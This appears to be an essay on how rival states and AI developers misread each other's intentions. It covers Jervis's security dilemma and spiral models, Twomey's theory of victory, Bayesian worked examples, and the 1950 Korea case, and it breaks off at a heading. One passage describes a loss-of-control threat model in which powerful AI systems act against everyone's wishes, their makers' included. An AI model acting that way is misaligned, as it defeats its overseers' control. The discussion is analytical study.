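# How rivals with different strategic doctrines and threat models misread each other's intentions

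## Intentions, doctrines and threat models

Governments have to judge their rivals' intentions mostly by watching what those rivals build, buy and announce. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) judge one another in much the same way. These judgements are often wrong, and the risk of error grows when the two sides disagree about what wins wars or what is dangerous, because each then judges the other's conduct by a standard the other does not use. Political scientists have studied this problem for half a century, largely through the two world wars and the Cold War, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

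Suppose that country B doubles the capacity of its data centres in a year, and that two analysts in country A look at the same satellite pictures. One believes that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI system will be able to disarm everyone else. She reads the construction as an attempt to get there first and wants A to speed up. Her colleague thinks B's government is afraid of falling behind, quite possibly behind A, and that speeding up would only frighten it more. The two analysts agree about how much B has built but disagree about what it plans to do with the new capacity.

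### What a rival plans, and why

An intention is what an actor plans to do, or would do in given circumstances. A capability is what the actor is able to do, which A's analysts can estimate from the pictures. A motive is the reason for the plan, and it differs from the intention because a frightened government and a greedy one can form the same plan.

Even in hindsight, whether a state's motives look offensive or defensive can depend on how far back one traces its goals. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2001) gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Some historians now think that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to press the United States over West Berlin, which makes the plan look offensive. But he probably cared so much about West Berlin because he wanted to prevent West Germany from getting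 nuclear weapons and to shore up East Germany, which makes the plan look defensive again.

A strategic doctrine is an actor's settled beliefs about how to use force or technology to reach its aims. The political scientist Christopher Twomey calls a military's beliefs about which forces and methods win wars its "theory of victory". Doctrine changes what a sensible actor does with the same weapons. Jervis (1988) explains in *War and Misperception* that two nuclear powers have little to gain by firing first if both expect any war to be unlimited or to centre on attacks against cities. If both instead think it crucial to deny the other any military advantage, they have more reason to strike early at each other's weapons and command posts.

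A threat model is an actor's account of who or what could harm it, and how. It affects which parts of a message the actor notices. Shortly before the Spanish-American War of 1898, President William McKinley gave a speech that he thought strongly warned Spain to make major concessions over Cuba or face American military intervention. The Spanish government worried more about American aid to the Cuban rebels than about an American declaration of war. It therefore searched the speech for references to such aid, dwelt on passages that McKinley considered minor, and passed quickly over those he considered vital.

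Officials can misread a rival by mirror-imaging, which means assuming that it reasons as they do. Jervis thinks they more often pay too little attention to the pressures on the rival, including pressures they create themselves.

### When is a belief a misperception?

Jervis uses the word "misperception" broadly, to cover wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgements of how others will react. For questions about intentions, it is enough to define a misperception as a belief about a rival that departs from the facts or from what the available evidence supported. The same person can misperceive a rival by one of these standards but not by the other.

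Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, correctly concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could in order to overturn the status quo. His explanation was that he "knew the Germans better" than the military officials who disagreed with him. This is a weak argument, and Jervis finds it unclear whether Vansittart had reasoned any better than they had or had more evidence. The accuracy of his conclusion therefore doesn't show that he reasoned well, since he may just have been lucky. Conversely, a careful analyst with good evidence can be unlucky and reach a reasonable belief that is false.

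Either standard is hard to apply. Historians have to separate what a leader believed from what he wanted others to think he believed, and some leaders form their beliefs afterwards to fit what they have already done. The rival's real intentions may stay unknown even when every archive is open. British officials argued before 1914 about whether Germany sought to dominate Europe, and Jervis holds that we still cannot be sure whether the answer that guided British policy was correct. People also hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. If an analyst thinks B is probably aggressive and B turns out not to be, that one case does not prove her wrong, just as one dry day does not refute a forecast of a 90% chance of rain.

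A misperception may precede a war without causing it. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, distinguishes errors about capabilities from errors about intentions, and errors about adversaries from errors about third states. He traces how these errors can lead to war through military overconfidence, failed appeasement and preemptive strikes, among other routes, and he treats the causal effect of a misperception as a separate problem. For example, the appeasers misread Hitler completely, but Jervis argues that seeing him accurately would not have prevented the war, because Britain and France would have fought earlier, on better terms.

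A little arithmetic explains why two analysts can look at the same pictures and stay as far apart as they were. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is aggressive, given that it has built the data centres, is

P(aggressive | builds) = P(builds | aggressive) × P(aggressive) / P(builds)

Suppose an aggressive B would double its capacity with probability 0.9 and a merely frightened B would do so with probability 0.8 (the numbers are invented). After seeing B double its capacity, an analyst who was 80% sure that B is aggressive becomes about 82% sure, and one who was 20% sure becomes about 22% sure. Their conclusions depend almost entirely on what they believed beforehand. Jervis makes the same point about the Cold War without numbers. He argues that hostile acts can come from the hope of gain or the fear of loss, so behaviour alone rarely shows which motive was behind them.

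A costly signal would move both analysts. Such an act conveys intention because an actor with other intentions would lose too much by it. Suppose that B now lets inspectors into the data centres, and that an aggressive B would do so with probability 0.1 and a frightened one with probability 0.6. The pessimist's probability that B is aggressive drops from 82% to about 43%, and the optimist's from 22% to about 4%. They still disagree, but both now think aggression is less likely. However, both analysts have to agree on how much an aggressor would lose by the act, and people with different doctrines may well disagree about that.

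### The security dilemma

Even governments with perfect judgement would face the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can bar the windows without alarming anybody but burglars. Before the First World War, Britain complained that a strong German navy could only be an offensive weapon. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, pointed out that if the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did build its navy as an instrument against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

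The logic resembles Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters do best by cooperating but each may desert for a rabbit if he doubts the rest. Suppose each state gets 4 points if both hold back from arming, 3 if it arms alone, 2 if both arm, and 0 if it holds back while the other arms. (The order is Jervis's; the points are only for illustration.) Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4p and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice only when p is above two thirds. If being the only unarmed state is worth −6 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 89%, even though neither state has become greedier. The threshold rises in the same way if the states only believe they have become more vulnerable.

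Leaders who do not understand the security dilemma make it worse, because they are sure their own state is innocent and so take a rival's objection as proof of the rival's guilt. When the US Senate held hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which claimed the treaty was directed against it should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Nobody in that exchange raised the possibility that the Soviet Union might object even if it were innocent.

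On some accounts, rivals can enter a conflict spiral without misreading each other. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of such spirals, in which states that seek only security still end up in competition. Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, an MIT teaching note, describes a security-dilemma spiral as a tragedy, because a state knows that its measures threaten others but sees no other way to be safe. He distinguishes this from two kinds of blunder. Some leaders wrongly believe that threats make others comply, and when the threats fail they conclude that they were too mild. Others injure a rival's interests without noticing, and then treat the rival's anger as unprovoked. For the first blunder, Van Evera recommends learning that states more often resist threats than bow to them, and for the second, studying the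 rival's interests and an honest history of one's own conduct. Neither remedy helps with the tragedy, because better information does not make it possible for both states to be safe. Jervis later wrote of "deep" security dilemmas of this sort, for example where each side feels secure only with the larger army.

### The spiral and deterrence models

Jervis's two models of conflict concern opposite mistakes.

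| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| War that inspired it | First World War | Second World War |
| What the rival wants | Security | Expansion |
| The mistake | Defenders take each other for aggressors | An aggressor takes a defender for weak |
| What makes matters worse | Threats | Concessions |
| Remedy | Reassurance and agreement | Firmness and credible threats |

Jervis admits that the two models only roughly fit the wars associated with them. He notes that judgements of intentions before 1914 may have been broadly accurate, and that Hitler would have fought in any case. The models are still useful for explaining why arguments over policy towards a rival become so heated and so hard to resolve. Jervis thinks that people who cite the models against each other mostly disagree about what the particular rival wants, even though they seem to disagree about how conflict works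 in general.

A state can underestimate or overestimate a rival's hostility, and guarding against one error leads to the other. The British were predisposed to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. Jervis grants that their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany that accepted the status quo, but Hitler's Germany did not, and the policy "helped destroy Europe". Overestimating hostility can seem prudent. Richard Perle, then an aide to the American senator Henry Jackson, argued for building up arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. If the Russians were aggressive, the United States would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted money. That reasoning leaves out the possibility that the weapons change how a frightened rival acts.

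A government that cannot tell whether its rival is an aggressor or a defender should look for a policy that will not fail disastrously if its guess is wrong, one firm enough to discourage an aggressor and reassuring enough to calm a defender. Jervis recommended this in 1988 and added that neither officials nor academics had fully worked out how to do it. Verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement, helps with reassurance. It relieves present worries and gives some warning of trouble, but even perfect inspection cannot guarantee what a rival will want in ten years.

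Rising hostility does not by itself prove that a spiral is at work. The United States and Japan exchanged threats and countermeasures through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and misperceptions were common. But the escalation mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, because Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather go to war than accept that dominance.

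Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, because threats are dramatic and memorable while acts of restraint go almost unnoticed. American statesmen, for instance, drew few inferences from the Soviet Union's signing of the Austrian State Treaty in 1955. His claim seems plausible but deserves only moderate confidence, since he acknowledges that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relations and know little about how accurately friendly states see each other.

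### Three fears about AI

Rivals in AI may disagree about something more basic than each other's aims, namely what the technology will do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The grouping is usable, although the survey is not disinterested. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues list addresses at ControlAI, a campaign group, and Conjecture, an AI company, and they end with a call for urgent international coordination.

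In the rival-dominance threat model, the chief danger is that a rival gains a decisive advantage from advanced AI. In this scenario, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, and progress then compounds, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses its lead to develop new weapons and defences, perhaps including missile defences good enough to defeat nuclear retaliation. It can then neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. The scenario depends on the leader being able to control what it has built.

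People who hold the loss-of-control threat model largely accept the forecast of fast progress but reject that assumption. They expect developers to build very powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them reliably pursue their operators' goals, and they fear that such systems could act against everyone's wishes, including their makers'. They therefore think it hardly matters which country builds such systems first.

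The ordinary-technology view is that AI is powerful but normal, with stakes that are mainly economic and military in familiar ways. People who hold this view tend to expect slower progress, and they worry about unemployment, concentrated wealth, mass manipulation and decisions that nobody is accountable for.

Amadori and colleagues use other labels: the dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. These are closer to forecasts than to military doctrines, and in places they match the threat models only loosely. Someone can accept the dominance forecast and welcome it if the right country wins; it becomes a threat model when the winner might be the rival. The extinction doctrine also covers outcomes in which humanity survives without power. The replacement doctrine includes near-total automation of human work, which not everybody would call ordinary. Amadori and colleagues also concede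 that many experts belong to more than one group, and that some who fear a rival's dominance also assign a substantial probability to losing control.

How country A's officials interpret country B's data centres also depends on which of these threat models they hold. An official who fears rival dominance sees an attempt to gain a decisive lead. An official who fears loss of control sees a danger to both countries, even if B means well, and might warn B to stop for its own sake. If B's leaders think mainly in terms of dominance, they will probably take that warning as a trick to slow them down, and if they see AI as an ordinary technology, they may not understand the concern. A can also infer little from B's construction about which view B holds. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* Amadori and colleagues quote, observes that people who see AI as only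 an important "normal" technology will still find reasons to stay ahead in it, and so will support at least some of the same actions as people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also asks whether mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of how destructive nuclear weapons were. It probably would not have, or not reliably, because it depended on both sides preferring any other outcome, even surrender, to nuclear war. A leader who thought the bomb was just a large conventional explosive would not have had that preference, and would have taken the other side's terror for a bluff. Both sides had to share the belief, but it did not have to be accurate in every detail. Jervis suggests that even an exaggerated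 fear of losing control in a crisis may have kept the superpowers away from the brink of war. Proposals for deterrence between AI powers face the same problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea that capable states would threaten to sabotage any AI project they perceived as an imminent threat to their survival. A government that sees AI as an ordinary technology would perceive no such threat in a rival's project, and might see a threat to sabotage its own project as plain aggression.

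Evidence about misreading comes in several kinds. Archives let historians compare what one government believed with what the other was privately planning. This is the closest thing to a direct test, but it usually comes decades late, and Jervis did not expect it to give an unambiguous answer even for the Cold War. Arms control records help answer the narrower question of how two governments interpreted the same inspection or clause. Experiments can establish cause because researchers can change one belief and hold the rest fixed, but their subjects do not face the stakes that governments do. War games add pressure and detail but are repeated only a few times, so they are better for finding out how a misreading could happen than for estimating how often it does. Doctrinal texts contain the beliefs that officials chose to write down, sometimes for foreign readers. The recent conduct of governments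 and AI companies bears most directly on the AI case, but it is also where observers are most likely to see what they expect, since most of the private records that might correct them are still closed.

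## How different doctrines lead to misreading

When governments mobilise troops or send a fleet as a warning, they expect the rival to draw the right conclusion. Twomey (2010), in *The Military Lens*, argues that such warnings often fail between states with different theories of victory, because each judges the other's forces by its own ideas of what wins battles. He studies strategic coercion, which he defines as attempts to change another state's choices through threats or limited violence. This includes deterring a rival from acting and pressing it to undo what it has done, but not total war or offers of reward.

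### Twomey's theory, step by step

The theory begins with militaries that hold different beliefs about how to win. These beliefs are broader than a plan for one campaign and narrower than a grand strategy. When Twomey wrote, the American military's theory of victory was to paralyse an enemy with airpower and precision-guided weapons and then, if necessary, follow up with mechanised troops and fast-moving infantry. Geography, budgets, technology, the last war and the habits of military organisations all shape these beliefs, and Twomey does not try to settle which matters most. His argument depends only on a doctrine being hard to change once a military has adopted it. The government buys weapons to suit it, and officers train by it and teach it to the politicians they advise.

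Each side then measures the other's forces by its own doctrine and tends to underrate them. Twomey gives seven reasons, some organisational and some psychological. Officers who resist an innovation at home are unlikely to think that it makes a foreign army formidable. Between the world wars, an influential group of American cavalry officers kept insisting that horses were better than tanks, and when war broke out in Europe the United States had only 28 tanks that were not obsolete. People who had to fight for a strategy inside their own government also tend to oversell it. Leaders understand best what they or their advisers have experienced. Napoleon planned his 1805 invasion of England as if sailing ships could keep to a timetable as his marching columns did.

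Military culture also affects what officers notice. People come to believe in choices they made for other reasons, and most people think too well of themselves. These two tendencies are present in any rivalry, but Twomey argues that they have more opportunity to distort estimates when doctrines differ. An analyst can estimate fairly well what one more enemy division would do, because his own army has divisions. Estimating what an unfamiliar kind of force would do takes more judgement, and flattering errors are harder to catch.

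Some of these examples support the theory less well than others. A cavalry officer who thought little of tanks would have thought little of them in any army, including his own. His story shows that militaries can misjudge war, but not that the difference between two countries' doctrines caused the mistake.

Underrating a rival can defeat deterrence in two ways. A state that overestimates its own strength may adopt a bolder policy than that strength can support. It may also miss the rival's warnings, because a threat to use forces it doesn't respect seems weak. For example, a foreign warship entering harbour means more to a government with a naval tradition than to one without. The state making the threat naturally threatens with the forces its own doctrine prizes, and overestimates how clear the threat will be.

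The two errors can combine. Suppose A's generals are sure B would lose a war. They assume B's generals know this too, and so expect B to hold back. But B's generals judge their chances by their own theory of victory and expect to do well. A has misjudged B's intention, even if it understood perfectly what B wanted.

In his memoirs, the German general Heinz Guderian recalled his amazement that France did not attack in the autumn of 1939, when most of the German army was in Poland. He and his colleagues concluded that the French hoped to avoid a serious fight. Twomey thinks the Germans mistook the effects of French doctrine for unwillingness to fight, because France held back mainly due to a doctrine that relied on fortified defence and neglected what fast armoured attacks could do.

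### What would count against the theory

Twomey derives eleven predictions. He expects states with different theories of victory to underrate each other more often than states with similar ones. He also expects their leaders to make threats in the style of their own doctrine, and seldom to discuss the rival's strategy in detail or recognise that its budget and geography call for different methods. When fighting starts, it should surprise them, but leaders like to hide surprise, so historians may have to infer it from hasty reinforcements or a sudden change of plan. Errors should be larger where doctrines differ more, and worst among the leaders most steeped in a doctrine.

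The theory would be hard to defend if states with very different doctrines usually estimated each other's strength correctly, or if states with similar doctrines made just as many mistakes. It would also be weakened if private papers showed that leaders ignored warnings from well-informed debates about the rival's methods. However, Twomey presents six of his eleven predictions only as things one "may" or "might" find, so not finding them is weak evidence against the theory.

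The theory also has to improve on a simpler one, that weak threats fail and strong threats succeed regardless of doctrine. Twomey calls this the weakness hypothesis and expects it to be partly true. The best tests are therefore strong threats that failed and weak ones that worked, such as the small American naval deployment that, by his account, put off a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 1950.

Twomey's best comparison for isolating the effect of doctrine is between Egypt and Israel before and after Egypt changed its doctrine. From 1956 until the early 1970s, he finds, the two had rather similar doctrines and read each other's signals and strength clearly. Egypt then developed a new doctrine because it could not compete by Israel's methods. Israel did not update its estimates enough, and it failed to anticipate the Egyptian attack of 1973. The countries, their cultures and much of the geography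 had stayed the same, so the change in doctrine is a plausible cause of the error. But Israel had also won overwhelmingly in 1967, which could have made its leaders overconfident regardless of Egypt's doctrine. The 1967 war also complicates the comparison, because two states that evidently read each other's strength well still went to war. The Arab side was acutely pessimistic about its chances, and Twomey attributes the war to Soviet manipulation of Egyptian fears.

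Twomey admits that his cases make a relatively easy test, because in some of them the doctrines were very different. Passing it therefore gives his theory only modest support. Burbach (2015), in a review also titled *The Military Lens*, judges that the book makes a strong case, but he is not a fully independent reviewer, since Twomey's preface thanks him for criticising the drafts.

The weakest part of Twomey's theory is its claim that states underestimate unfamiliar forces. In the 1930s, the Royal Air Force believed in bombing an enemy's homeland, while Germany had designed its air force mainly to support ground troops. According to Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception*, Germany had no doctrine, plans or aircraft for strategic bombardment. By Twomey's logic, the British should have underestimated the German air force. Instead they feared that it would wipe out London at the start of a war,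 and they overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25.

Jervis thinks innocent error explains only part of this. The RAF's existence as a separate service rested on the value of strategic bombing, so it had reason to believe that Germany was planning to use it too. Supporters of appeasement could cite German bombers as a reason to conciliate Hitler, and opponents could cite them as a reason to rearm. Twomey accepts that organisations with a strong motive to exaggerate a threat will often succeed, and says he did not design his study to weigh that motive against the pressures towards underestimation. This is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because an investigator has to establish beforehand who stood to gain from exaggerating the threat.

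The British case suggests that observers' own doctrine can lead them to underrate or overrate a rival. Observers who notice that a rival fights differently may look down on its methods and underrate it, while those who don't notice may assume it has the plans and forces they would have in its place. This mirror-imaging can produce fear as easily as contempt.

### Why the errors last

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) gives several reasons why a wrong picture of a rival often persists even as evidence comes in.

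The most general reason is that people fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and they hold the belief confidently. In an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, people took longer to identify playing cards of the wrong colour, such as a red spade, than ordinary ones, and sometimes mistook them for ordinary cards at first. Once they had correctly recognised one such card, they spotted others much faster. A military that has never met a rival's way of fighting may similarly mistake it for a familiar one, and could suffer heavy losses in a war before learning to recognise it.

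Jervis argues that this habit need not be irrational. Scientists explain away odd results all the time, and would get nowhere if they revised their theories after each one, though they sometimes miss a discovery as a result. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, assumed that he had made a mistake, and so failed to discover Neptune. Statesmen have even more reason to resist surprising evidence, because a rival may have planted it. Churchill and Vansittart were right about Hitler, but it is not clear that they treated the evidence better than their opponents did. Churchill fitted each ambiguous German act into his own theory, much as Chamberlain did. Even so, Jervis thinks that officials and scholars err more often by clinging to a view than by giving it up too easily.

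People also assume that their own peaceful aims are obvious, and seldom ask how those aims look to others. Thomas Sanderson, formerly the senior official at the British Foreign Office, was an exception. Responding to a 1907 memorandum on the German threat, he suggested that the British Empire must look to foreigners like a sprawling giant with "gouty fingers and toes" that screamed whenever anyone came near, though few of his countrymen agreed.

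A related mistake is to assume that the receiver of a message knows what the sender knows. This happens even within one government. On 27 November 1941, Washington told General Walter Short in Hawaii to expect "hostile action" at any moment, meaning an attack from outside. Short was preoccupied with saboteurs and thought it meant sabotage. Washington also wrongly believed that Short had seen the intercepted Japanese messages that made a surprise attack seem possible. A signal made with ships and troops is even easier to misread than a written message between two offices of the same army.

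In 1941, Japan's leaders misjudged the kind of war the United States would fight. They expected an attack on Pearl Harbor to bring the Americans into a war, but many thought it would be limited and end in a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. American leaders knew their own outlook so well that they hardly considered that anyone could think this. A threat to fight would not have been enough to deter Japan, because its leaders already expected the Americans to fight. The United States needed to convince them that it would keep fighting after early defeats.

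Finally, governments see a rival as more unified and disciplined than it is. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle the dispute. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Outsiders see the finished policy but not the bargaining and blunders behind it, so they look for a plan that explains all of it.

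Twomey's theory faces a version of this objection because it assigns each state a single theory of victory. In the 1930s, the RAF insisted that only counter-bombing could deter an attacker. Sir Thomas Inskip, the civilian minister who coordinated defence, saw that new technology allowed fighters to shoot down enough bombers to make defence possible. A German analyst looking for a single British theory of air war would have had to choose between these two views.

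Jervis calls these claims hypotheses and supports them with historical examples he chose and experiments on individuals. He warns that states are not individuals and that psychological findings should be applied to organisations only with great care. The examples show that each error occurs, but not how often.

### The same evidence, two conclusions

The two analysts who studied B's data centres stayed far apart because they started with different beliefs. Different views of a rival's doctrine can drive people apart even when they start in the same place. This is easiest to see with Bayes' rule in its odds form:

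posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability that the rival is aggressive divided by the probability that it is defensive. The likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates the two possibilities. For a missile build-up, it is

P(build-up | aggressive) / P(build-up | defensive)

Suppose, for illustration, that two analysts both put the chance that a rival is aggressive at 0.3, which gives prior odds of about 0.43. The rival then expands its missile force. Both analysts think an aggressive rival would do this with probability 0.9. The first assumes that a defensive rival would have little use for the missiles, and puts its chance of building them at 0.2. Her likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which raises the odds to about 1.93 and the probability of aggression to 0.66. The second knows that the rival's doctrine treats missiles as the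 main way to discourage an attack, and puts the chance that a defensive rival would build them at 0.7. His likelihood ratio is only about 1.29, which raises his probability to 0.36. If two more signals of the same strength follow, each independent of the others, her probability rises to about 0.98 and his to about 0.48.

| Signals seen | Analyst who does not know the doctrine | Analyst who knows the doctrine |
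|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Two | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Three | 0.98 | 0.48 |

The first analyst has reasoned correctly from a mistaken premise. She is now almost certain of her conclusion, and each new event has seemed to confirm it.

Her estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the three signals are independent. If they all came from one decision, such as a single five-year plan, the second and third would add almost nothing, and her estimate should have stopped near 0.66. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis explains that people tend to miss this because they don't realise how much their own beliefs affect their reading of events. They count several events as separate confirmations when someone with other beliefs would have read all of them differently.

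Evidence that is equally likely under two theories should not favor either, yet people often take it as support for the one they already believe. Before the German invasion of Norway in 1940, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships heading toward Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took their course as confirmation. But ships sent to invade Norway would at first have followed the same course. Jervis draws the same lesson from Hitler's early demands. While Hitler claimed only areas with German populations, his conduct fitted both unlimited ambition and a wish to unite all Germans. Observers could not tell the two apart until he took over Czechoslovakia.

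The same numbers can describe Twomey's missed warning. Here 0.3 is the chance that a rival will fight over some issue, and the signal is a mass of light infantry at the border. The rival's doctrine holds that infantry decides wars, so it would not lightly move these troops as a bluff, and 0.2 is a realistic chance that a bluffing rival would do so. An observer who thinks that only tanks and aircraft matter assumes that a bluffing rival would readily move infantry, and puts that chance at 0.7. He then estimates the chance that the rival will fight at 0.36, when it should be 0.66. Ignorance of the rival's doctrine leads to too little alarm here, whereas it led to too much in the missile example.

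Knowing a rival's doctrine helps only if that knowledge is accurate. A rival that wants to hide an offensive plan has good reason to publish a defensive doctrine, and an analyst who believes it will underestimate the threat. One partial safeguard, which Jervis recommends, is to decide in advance what evidence would count for and against one's theory. Here, that means writing down both probabilities in the ratio before the rival acts.

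### Rival explanations

Other scholars explain failed warnings and mistaken judgements without giving doctrine any special role. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when a settlement could spare both sides the costs of war. Let p be the chance that A would win a war against B over a prize worth 1, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting, and B would rather concede any share below p + b than fight. If p is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1, both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

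The range of acceptable deals can disappear if the two sides disagree about p. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.5, A will insist on at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.6. No deal is possible whenever the gap between the two estimates is larger than the combined costs of war. Fearon holds that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a gap must come from private information, such as a secret weapon or an unusual willingness to suffer. A state cannot close the gap just by telling its rival that it is strong, because weak states have reason to say the same.

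Twomey presents his theory as a contribution to this line of work, with doctrine as a neglected reason why rivals' estimates differ. His theory changes that work more than this description suggests, because leaders with different doctrines can know the same facts and still disagree about who would win. To tell whether missing information or doctrine caused a disagreement, an investigator could look for cases where one side learned facts it had lacked. If a government's estimate moved towards its rival's after its spies reported the rival's true strength, the disagreement came from private information. If its officers had counted the enemy's troops correctly all along but thought little of them, doctrine explains more.

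Some cases fit both explanations. A state whose doctrine depends on surprise cannot reveal its strength without losing it, so the doctrine creates a reason for secrecy. Egypt in 1973 had both a new doctrine and an interest in concealing its attack. Fearon also describes how war can start without any misreading. A declining state may fight because a rising one cannot credibly promise to honour today's bargain once it is stronger. Papers showing that the declining state understood its rival accurately and feared the rival's growth would support that explanation over Twomey's.

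Andrew Kydd is more hopeful in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), arguing that a trustworthy state can often prove itself with a costly signal. His leading example is the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions, including large unilateral cuts in conventional forces. Kydd also argues that beliefs updated in this way should tend towards the truth, so when distrust persists, there is a fair chance that at least one side is untrustworthy.

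Twomey's argument matters here because, as with the inspections of B's data centres, the side receiving a signal has to recognise what the sender gave up. Suppose that the first analyst, after one missile signal, puts the probability that the rival is aggressive at 0.66, and the rival then scraps a third of its tanks. If she thinks that tanks win wars, she might expect an aggressive rival to do this with probability 0.1 and a defensive one with probability 0.6, and her estimate would fall to about 0.24. If she thinks that tanks are obsolete, she might raise the aggressive rival's probability to 0.5, and her estimate would fall only to about 0.62, although the rival gave up the same tanks. A concession that is a large sacrifice under one side's doctrine but a small one under the other's would help distinguish Kydd's theory from Twomey's. If it builds trust anyway, Kydd's theory can explain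 the result largely without Twomey's. Experiments on costly signals can vary the size of the sacrifice directly, which is rarely possible with historical cases.

Sebastian Rosato (2015) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that states cannot be confident about each other's intentions. Leaders keep their intentions in their heads or in secret papers, and the indicators available to outsiders, such as a state's ideology, institutions, arms or past behaviour, are consistent with both benign and hostile aims. In Bayesian terms, he thinks the likelihood ratios are all close to 1. He concludes that great powers cannot trust one another for long and are bound to compete.

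The missile example gives this view some support. Knowing the doctrine showed the second analyst only that the build-up was poor evidence of the rival's intentions, and he finished at 0.48, close to complete uncertainty. Such knowledge may also fail to prevent an arms race. With the payoffs used earlier for the security dilemma, restraint was the better choice only if the probability that the rival would hold back was above two thirds. If a defensive rival always holds back and an aggressive one never does, both analysts start just above that threshold, at 0.70, and fall below it after a single signal, though the informed analyst is only slightly below, at about 0.64.

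But Rosato's conclusion needs more than uncertainty. A government that thinks aggression is about as likely as not has reason to hedge and look for better evidence, while one that is 98% sure may prepare to strike first. Twomey is also mostly concerned with whether a state will fight over a particular issue in the coming weeks, while Rosato is also concerned with what it will want years from now, when it may have other leaders. Both could be right, but their claims conflict if Rosato's extends to crises. Historians can test his claim about crises by comparing governments that had studied a rival's doctrine with governments that had not. If the first group predicted the rival's next move no better than the second, Rosato would have the stronger case.

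## China and the United States in 1950

The Korean War provides the main archival test of Twomey's theory. According to the American National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), the Soviet Union and the United States had divided Korea at the 38th parallel in 1945 to organise the surrender of Japanese troops there. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The United States led a United Nations force to defend the South, and on 15 September General Douglas MacArthur broke the invasion by landing troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines. The Americans then had to decide whether to pursue the North Koreans across the parallel, and China had to decide whether to fight the Americans if they did.

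Twomey compares three attempts at deterrence that the two states made that year, using American archives and Chinese-language documents.

| | Crossing the 38th parallel | Crossing the Yalu River | Invading Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tried to deter whom | China, the United States | The United States, China | The United States, China |
| Difference between doctrines | Large | Large | Small |
| Result | American troops crossed | Chinese troops crossed | China postponed the invasion |

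The same two governments, under the same leaders, took part in all three cases, so their ideologies and general hostility cannot easily explain why deterrence worked once and failed twice. Twomey thinks the outcomes differed because the two sides' doctrines were far apart on land and close together at sea. He measures this difference from each side's military writings and the make-up of its forces before looking at how each side read the other's signals, which keeps him from inferring a difference in doctrine from the failure he wants to explain. Burbach calls the choice of cases wise because most things stay constant apart from the differences between the Chinese army and navy.

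### Two theories of victory

American planners expected a general war with the Soviet Union and intended to win it from the air. As Twomey describes, their emergency plan of October 1949 called for attacks on more than a hundred Soviet cities, with over seventy atomic bombs in reserve. Another plan, for an imaginary war in 1957, proposed up to 435 atomic bombs in the first month. By mid-1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and 225 aircraft that could carry them. On the ground, the army believed in tanks, artillery and close cooperation with aircraft. On paper an infantry division had 143 tanks, but divisions in the Far East had only 22. Few people had thought about limited war, and when North Korea attacked, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson admitted that his department had no war plan for Korea.

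China's leaders had just won a civil war with infantry. Their doctrine of "People's War" relied on numbers and guerrilla tactics, and they designed it above all to defeat an invasion of China. Chairman Mao Zedong taught his commanders to give up ground, deceive the enemy about their strength, surround isolated units and accept a long war. In 1946 he had told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the atomic bomb was a "paper tiger" and that the people, not one or two new weapons, decide the outcome of a war.

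### China's warnings

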